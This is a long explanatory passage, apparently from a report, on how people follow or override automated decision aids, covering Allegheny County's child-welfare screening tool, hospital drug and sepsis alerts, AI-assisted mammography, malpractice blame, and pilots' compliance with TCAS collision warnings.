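The results also don't show that workers recognised faulty scores. A screener who read a family's long record and recommended an investigation, without thinking much about the low score, would look the same in the data. Workers avoided many of the mistakes the glitch could have caused, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have detected the glitch itself if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score.

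### Three ways to measure the racial gap

Workers who depart from the score to correct errors could also widen or narrow the gap between how often the county investigates Black and white families. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reported that workers cut this gap from 20 percentage points to 9. The 20-point gap is hypothetical. It assumes the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, a policy it never adopted. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. It actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%.

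The comparison shows what workers' discretion achieved relative to full automation, but it cannot show whether the tool narrowed the gap. That requires knowing the gap before August 2016, which Cheng and colleagues put at 11.3 points. By their figures, the county's actual gap fell by only about 2 points. The cut-off of 15 also matters because it gave the second-largest hypothetical gap of all the cut-offs from 10 to 20, although the workers' gap was smaller than the hypothetical one at every cut-off in that range.

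Rittenhouse and colleagues used almost 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019 to measure the change from earlier practice directly. They found that the gap fell by 3.3 points, from about 11. Their estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else affected Black and white families differently when the tool was introduced. Vaithianathan, a co-author, also worked with the county to develop the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

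| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap with the tool | Gap if the algorithm decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | About 11 points | 3.3 points lower | Not measured |

The studies define their samples differently and cover different periods. Fogliato and colleagues, who found no change, used data that end in December 2017, when the glitch was still hiding most of the mandatory flags. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed mainly among high-risk families, for whom the software defaults to an investigation. If the default narrowed the gap by making workers treat those families more alike, much of that effect would not appear in data from the glitch period.

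The county also compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation* (2019) aimed to test whether the tool reduced disparities between similar children of different races, and to measure its effects on accuracy, workload and consistency between screeners. In its 2024 review of the research, DHS concluded that the tool was reducing racial disparities. The review highlights an 83% fall in the gap among the highest-risk referrals, from 10.6 to 1.8 points, reported in a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and her co-authors. The published fall across all referrals is much smaller, at a little under a third.

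According to Cheng and colleagues, some workers departed from the score to reduce racial disparities, while others narrowed the gap without meaning to. Several said they did not consider race in their decisions. Many thought the tool gave inflated scores to families with long records in public systems, so they discounted those scores. Black families in the county tend to have longer records, so discounting those scores would narrow the gap. Five caseworkers did consider a family's race, to allow for bias among the people who phoned the hotline.

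### Monthly meetings and written reasons

Researchers from the same group spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that several workers described pressure to agree with the tool. At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but workers sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One participant described helping screeners through such cases because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted that they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement.

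An override also required a written explanation. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people stop and think, and to collect reports of possible errors. Workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they got a reply, it often explained why the score had been right, and some stopped giving feedback. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. If so, studies of its first two years may overstate how readily staff override it today.

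People may also underestimate how much a score affects them. One screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed their recommendation. But during the observation, the same screener saw a high score and switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the mandatory threshold, so no rule required the switch.

Training did little to correct such misunderstandings. Workers had learned how to run the tool, but few could recall anyone explaining which factors it used or how much each one counted. The county withheld these details because it feared that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented anyway, guessing scores before running the tool or leaving out a family member and running it again to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, several believed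 that a larger family always meant a higher score, although having more children lowered it.

There was also disagreement about the score's purpose. Screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years. One screener pointed out that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, since only the county can remove a child. Screeners may therefore have overridden some scores because they were judging immediate safety, rather than because they disagreed with the estimated risk of removal.

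Allegheny County DHS acknowledged many of these complaints in 2024 and planned a training module for new staff and individual feedback on overrides that improved or weakened performance. This feedback could help workers learn when to trust their own judgement, but it could also make overriding feel riskier if they see it as another form of monitoring.

### A score without a default in Colorado

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a similar tool with much weaker rules. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams would see the score, a number from 1 to 20 that again predicted removal from the home within two years. Those teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the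 report and reached an initial view, whereas the supervisor in Allegheny County received it together with the report. The Douglas County teams were supposed to consider the score before the final decision, but the rules did not require them to do anything in response to it, however high or low it was.

The Douglas County teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score did not favor either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped, but nobody discussed it. Screeners in Allegheny County had the same difficulty with scores from 10 to 14.

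Very high and very low scores got more attention, though rarely enough to change a decision. When an extreme score matched the team's view, caseworkers took it as confirmation, and the researchers never saw them question it. When it did not match, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old records or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked information from the current report. The last point was true, because the model did not use the new allegation. But caseworkers raised these objections only against scores they disagreed with, so the scores were unlikely to correct a mistaken first impression.

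The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score, both towards more caution. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that nobody could rule out as a sign of abuse. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to refer new allegations of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already investigating the family.

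Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between the scores and the teams' decisions, which they take as evidence that the scores had little influence. The result is surprising even if nobody looked at the scores, because caseworkers and a tool that were both good at recognising the same kind of danger should have agreed to some extent. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the scores and the decisions were based on different information or addressed different questions.

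Allegheny County's defaults and monitoring probably contributed to its tool's greater influence, but the counties also differ in when staff see the score and in whether they decide alone or in a group. The Colorado recordings date from soon after the county introduced its tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them.

### Why workers could still disagree

Allegheny County made it harder to depart from a high score, yet its workers avoided many of the errors that the glitch could have caused. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval only when they decided not to investigate a flagged family, and in most of the errors the software showed a score that was too low and no flag. A screener could recommend an investigation in those cases without giving any special reason, and was unlikely to be blamed for being careful. The glitch therefore mainly provides evidence about departures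 that were easy and carried little risk for the worker.

Even for flagged families, the approval rule was weaker than it sounds, because a supervisor already made the final decision in every case. The rule added only a written reason and the possibility that the analytics team would ask about it. Supervisors overrode mandatory screen-ins fairly often. Cheng and colleagues report a rate of 21%, counted by child. The 66% figure from De-Arteaga and colleagues implies a rate of about a third, though for a shorter period and a different sample.

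Supervisors also had a reason to override the tool, which worked against the pressure from management. Every unnecessary investigation took up a caseworker's time, and caseworkers complained to supervisors about weak cases. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if it relied on the tool alone.

Workers also had information that the tool lacked. They could ask the person making the report how they knew the family and whether they had a motive to exaggerate. Kawakami and colleagues describe a high score that seemed to come from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, the tool gave a low score because it had no information about a visiting relative who might have been dangerous. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, which raised the score without any new danger to the child.

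The glitch was also unusually easy to work around, because the tool had missed records that screeners could still open on their own computers. An error in how the model weighed those records would have been much harder to notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that showing the score without an explanation may have helped, because workers who had a convenient summary of the file might have stopped reading the original. The workers wanted explanations, and they and the researchers could both be right. A list of the main factors would make some errors easier to spot, but it could also discourage people from looking for anything not on the list.

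The hotline's staff had some time to read each file. The two supervisors the researchers observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes, after a screener had gathered the facts. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They could also ask each other for advice, as staff in Allegheny County often did across their desks. One screener there said that they usually followed the tool more when in a hurry, so a busier hotline might correct fewer errors under the same rules.

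Finally, many of the people who handled calls during the glitch had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a family from the records alone. By 2021, four of the nine screeners interviewed had never done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether such workers would do as well with a faulty score, but they cannot answer this with their data, which end in 2017.

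## Hospital warnings and blocked orders

Screeners in Allegheny County had several minutes to consider one score per family, but doctors who order drugs on a hospital computer may see many automated warnings in a day, each in the middle of another task. The ordering software compares a new prescription with the patient's other drugs. If its database lists two of them as a risky combination, it interrupts the doctor with a drug-interaction alert. The alert describes the possible harm and often recommends extra monitoring, a different dose or stopping one of the drugs, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*.

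A hospital can make the same warning more or less binding by changing what the doctor has to do to keep the order:

| Design | What the doctor must do to keep the order |
|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing; the text appears beside the order |
| Dismissible pop-up | Close the window |
| Pop-up that demands a reason | Type a reason or pick one from a list |
| Hard stop | Get someone else to lift the block, if the hospital offers a way to do so |

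*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai whose software used three levels of alert. The software flagged almost 124,000 prescriptions in 2024. When it just notified the doctor, only 1% of the flagged prescriptions did not go out. This share was 54% when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97% when revision was compulsory.

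The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the kind of problem flagged may explain part of the difference. Doctors dropped or replaced 68% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged as unsuitable for the diagnosis. Doctors can correct a dose quickly, but they would have to rethink the treatment if they accepted that the drug was unsuitable.

The middle level was also easier to get past than it sounds. When doctors gave a reason, 97% of their prescriptions went out. A pharmacist who was online could object, but the prescription went out if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions. They objected to 220, and doctors rejected 60 of those objections.

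### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

Doctors override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an earlier review of 16 articles, put the average at 90%.

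A high override rate does not necessarily mean careless prescribing. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, and only five studies looked at what happened to patients. Some recorded overrides may in fact follow the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient "as recommended". For another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice, but the doctors may also have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

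Alert fatigue usually means that people see so many useless warnings that they stop paying attention to the useful ones, although researchers have no standard definition. Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, of which 10 contain a dangerous combination. The software flags 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the 990 harmless orders (10%). The doctors see 108 warnings, with 11 false alarms for each useful one. A doctor who reads every warning carefully and overrides only the false ones has an override rate of 92%, while one who dismisses all 108 unread has a rate of 100% and is still right 92% of the time.

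Suppose the hospital restricts the software to the most serious interactions, and it then flags 8 of the 10 dangerous orders and 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20. Doctors would see about 2.5 false alarms for each useful warning. This version would look less safe in a laboratory test because it misses one more dangerous order. But if doctors read all of its warnings and only half of the earlier version's, they will notice 8 dangerous orders instead of 4 or 5.

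Doctors may pay little attention to the severity of the possible reaction when they respond to drug-allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 of these alerts in 2023, an average of 11 per patient. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the alerts about non-life-threatening reactions and 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening ones.

Doctors respond very differently to some narrower warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genetic tests showed they break these drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the published counts imply 96% when the patient had not. Earlier use without trouble is evidence that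 the warning matters less for that patient, so many of the overrides for patients with earlier use may have been sensible.

### A trial of a near-hard stop

If doctors dismiss most warnings, a hospital may be tempted to block the orders that trigger them instead. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010. The trial dealt with orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together.

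In August 2006, the researchers randomly divided almost 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals into two groups. One group continued to get the phone calls. The other got a pop-up that blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second route only seven times.

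The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57%) and in 20 of 148 comparable cases in the phone-call group (14%). The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end. Even a near-hard stop may therefore become less effective as people get used to it.

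The university's ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether denying it to half the clinicians was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for unintended effects every month. They found four patients whose treatment the block had delayed or prevented. One got the antibiotic three days late, one who was critically ill did not get it as a preventive treatment, and two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The board stopped the trial after about six months. None of the four patients was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

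The alerts in the blocked group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or omitted. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The measure of success could not show whether they did, because a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic the patient urgently needed would count as a success.

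A stronger block makes people comply more often whether the warning is right or wrong. The table below applies the trial's two response rates to 100 imaginary orders, on the assumption that clinicians give way equally often in both cases:

| | Warning right in 90 of 100 cases | Warning right in 30 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 14% compliance | 13 dangerous orders stopped, 1 needed order blocked | 4 stopped, 10 blocked |
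| 57% compliance | 51 stopped, 6 blocked | 17 stopped, 40 blocked |

With the more accurate warning, the near-hard stop prevents 38 more dangerous orders and blocks about 4 more necessary ones. With the less accurate warning, it prevents 13 more dangerous orders and blocks 30 more necessary ones, which could still be justified if a dangerous order did far more damage than a delay. In general, the near-hard stop does more good than harm when the number of correct warnings per wrong one exceeds the harm of a blocked necessary order divided by the harm of a dangerous one.

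Clinicians probably try harder to get a blocked order through when they are sure the patient needs it. If so, giving them quick access to a pharmacist who can lift the block would release a larger share of the necessary orders than of the dangerous ones. Access has to be quick because the patients with the strongest case for an exception may also be the ones most harmed by a delay.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

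Diagnostic software can also affect a doctor's decision without blocking anything or asking for a reason. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that the EDPS cites as evidence of automation bias. The researchers showed 27 radiologists suggested categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

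| Readers | Number | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still chose the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

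The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The comparison is also between correct and wrong suggestions, so some of the gap may be due to help from the correct ones.

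Later experiments also show that wrong suggestions can mislead readers, but their results for experts differ. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group.

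A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who detected 71% of the cancers without AI but only 39% with it in cases where the AI had missed the cancer. Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In another study that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately flawed advice by a language model still reasoned less accurately. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the bad advice.

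A person can also recognise the right answer and still follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19% of the cases where trainees had identified the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their plan for the patient to match the AI's mistaken estimate.

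AI feedback can still improve radiologists' accuracy overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, feedback on X-ray images raised radiologists' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback improves their average accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than about 26% of cases. Students gained 13 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so their threshold is about 42%.

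The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so readers with AI support found more cancers without missing more.

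### Blame for disagreeing with AI

Dratsch suggests that radiologists may be less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions. That depends on what they expect to be blamed for. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one, the radiologist failed to spot bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's result differed:

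| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty" and suggests that people imagine AI gets everything right. That may be part of it, but the jurors also had a good reason to distinguish between the cases, because only a radiologist who dismisses a warning has been prompted to look again. How much that prompt should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

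Doctors can also face penalties of this kind when AI recommends a treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports a study in which a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended standard care, doctors faced less risk of liability if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. The recommendation gave them some protection, much as Kentucky's law may have protected judges who released defendants.

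The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reported in March 2026 on a second experiment by Bernstein's group, with 282 mock jurors. In one version, the radiologist looked at the brain scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and wrongly found no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

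A hospital that adopted the second workflow could make it less risky for its radiologists to disagree with the software. But two readings take longer than one, and many hospitals buy such software to save time.

The experiments used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The results may still affect practice, because lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when negotiating a settlement, and doctors may consider it when deciding whether to dismiss a warning. Baird, a co-author of both experiments, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to do it. Patients then face unnecessary scans, tests and worry. This is plausible, but Sánchez classifies the claim that AI leads to more defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

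In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and that they give a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. Most override forms require an explanation only from people who disagree, whereas Sokol's rule would make agreeing take the same effort.

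### Nurses and sepsis alerts

A doctor can usually dismiss a warning without asking anyone, but a nurse may need permission. This difference matters particularly for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that hospitals have to treat fast. Many US hospitals use software that searches patient records for early signs of sepsis and alerts staff. The alert is only a prediction, but a hospital protocol turns it into an instruction by specifying what a nurse must do next, such as drawing blood or starting fluids.

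Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the alert was wrong because the software had not allowed for the leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol and draw blood unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew the blood, which exposed the patient to a risk of infection, and the test was negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account from a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report.

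The hospital replied that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses did not face discipline for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care". It also said that a nurse who disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. The two accounts conflict over discipline, but in both, a nurse has to involve a doctor when doubting an alert and not when following it.

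Other nurses report similar limits. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the 24% may not apply to nurses in general.

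The burden on nurses also depends on how often the alerts are wrong. Sánchez cites an independent test of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. Across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who had to draw blood after every alert would do so about eight times to find one case, and would still need to watch for the patients the model missed. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found its model improved outcomes, and that a newer version performs better.

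An unnecessary blood test usually does little harm, but other steps in a sepsis protocol can be dangerous. *Scientific American* describes an elderly woman with very low blood pressure who arrived at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. After a sepsis alert, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction and Hart refused. His objection prevailed because a doctor with the authority to change the order happened to overhear them and prescribed a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

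Letting nurses ignore any alert they doubted would also have risks. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a different system, developed at Johns Hopkins University. In a study of more than 764,000 patient encounters, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts. Clinicians may have acted more often for patients who were easier to help, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. At UC San Diego, another sepsis model alerts nurses, who then review the patient with a doctor. This lets the nurse object before treatment starts, as long as a doctor is available quickly.

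Nurses have also tried to influence these systems before hospitals adopt them. The union contract at UC Davis allowed Beebe, a union representative, to request a formal discussion with management before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs and sends alerts. She asked how quickly nurses would have to respond and felt that managers had few clear answers. The hospital piloted the device in 2023 and abandoned it after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. A right to discuss a new system in advance is weaker than a right to override its alerts at the bedside, where nurses still have to decide whether to act on each one.

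## Collision warnings and automatic trim in aircraft

An airline pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to follow an automated system. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can look for a doctor, but a pilot who consults the air traffic controller can make matters worse. Two cockpit systems constrain pilots in very different ways. TCAS, which warns of collisions, gives instructions that pilots can easily ignore, but international rules require pilots to follow them. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, moved the aircraft's tail itself instead of giving instructions, and pilots who disagreed had to overcome it physically.

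### How TCAS works

Each airliner carries a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and uses the replies to track how quickly they are approaching. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that gives the pilots time to look for it and prepare. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "level off, level off".

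When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The computers can also change the instructions during the manoeuvre, according to the aviation news site 50SKYSHADES. Pilots have 5 seconds to respond to the first resolution advisory and 2.5 seconds for any that follow, according to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic.

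### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

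| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew starts down two seconds later | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | The aircraft is still descending |
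| 13 | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev crew had noticed that the two instructions conflicted. Three seconds after the first TCAS "climb" alert, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed it out. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, but pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated his instruction. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was ahead on the right, when it was coming from the left.

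The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the Tupolev crew never told him about its advisory. The Boeing crew's report came too late to help.

The BFU blamed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it, but also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation website, says that a guide for pilots described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. It adds that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, changed its rules in November 2003 to give resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that pilots must tell the controller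 immediately if an advisory requires them to depart from an instruction.

### Why one crew's obedience depends on the other's

The Boeing crew followed the TCAS instruction to descend. If they had ignored it and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. Descending was dangerous only because the Tupolev crew descended too.

Suppose TCAS tells one crew to descend and the other to climb. The aircraft need to move in opposite directions, so each crew should comply if it thinks the other probably will, and do the opposite if it thinks the other probably won't. Whether crews follow TCAS or the controller matters less than whether they all make the same choice, just as drivers all need to use the same side of the road, whichever side that is. The BFU likewise concluded that TCAS "only makes sense" if crews worldwide comply, and that stopping to check an advisory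 with the controller would defeat its purpose.

This reason to follow a recommendation does not apply to a bail judge, because one judge's decision to release someone does not make it dangerous for another judge to detain someone else. A pilot may know things that TCAS does not, but the most important fact is what the other crew is about to do, and the pilot cannot reliably tell that by looking out of the window.

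Often only one aircraft in an encounter receives an advisory, so the need to coordinate the two aircraft cannot justify following every advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace for EUROCONTROL. They found that only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters that had any. In those encounters, the reasons to follow the advisory are that the pilot has little time and that another aircraft's path is hard to judge by eye.

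Engineers have also made TCAS less dependent on both crews obeying it. Under version 7.0, the software could fail to reverse its instructions when one crew disobeyed and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, detects when a crew is not responding correctly and can reverse the other crew's instructions, but only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach. The crews at Überlingen had 36 seconds, so there would have been time for a reversal, although the Boeing crew would still have had to stop descending and climb in time.

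### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski assessed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Pilots followed only 37.9% of them by a strict method, which checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after 8 seconds. Even an ideal pilot can fail this test, because a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the standard descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, for a total of 8.1 seconds.

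A more lenient method allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. By this method, pilots fully followed 55% of advisories and responded weakly to another 31%. The method covers 894 advisories to climb, descend or level off:

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270) | Level off (624) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 65% |
| Moved the right way, but too weakly | 39% | 28% |
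| No response | 23% | 2% |
| Moved the wrong way | 3% | 0% |
| Moved more than required | 3% | 4% |

The difference between the columns probably reflects what pilots already planned to do, as well as their trust. TCAS typically issues a level-off advisory when pilots are climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude where they already plan to level off, so following it means levelling off sooner. An instruction to climb or descend often requires a manoeuvre the pilots had not planned. When TCAS issued such an instruction to an aircraft in level flight, as at Überlingen, pilots made no measurable response in 24 of 38 cases.

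The choice of method also affects how alarming the results look. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, publicised a figure from an earlier edition that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Under the lenient method the figure is 1%, because it does not count pilots who were already moving the wrong way and had not yet managed to reverse. By the end of 2025, IATA had added this method to the system airlines use to share flight data, so they can compare their pilots' responses with those of pilots at other airlines.

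Pilots themselves report fewer failures. In EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey, which drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries, they reported not following, or not precisely following, about 11% of advisories. Pilots may be reluctant to admit mistakes, and they may also believe they complied when radar would show a weak response.

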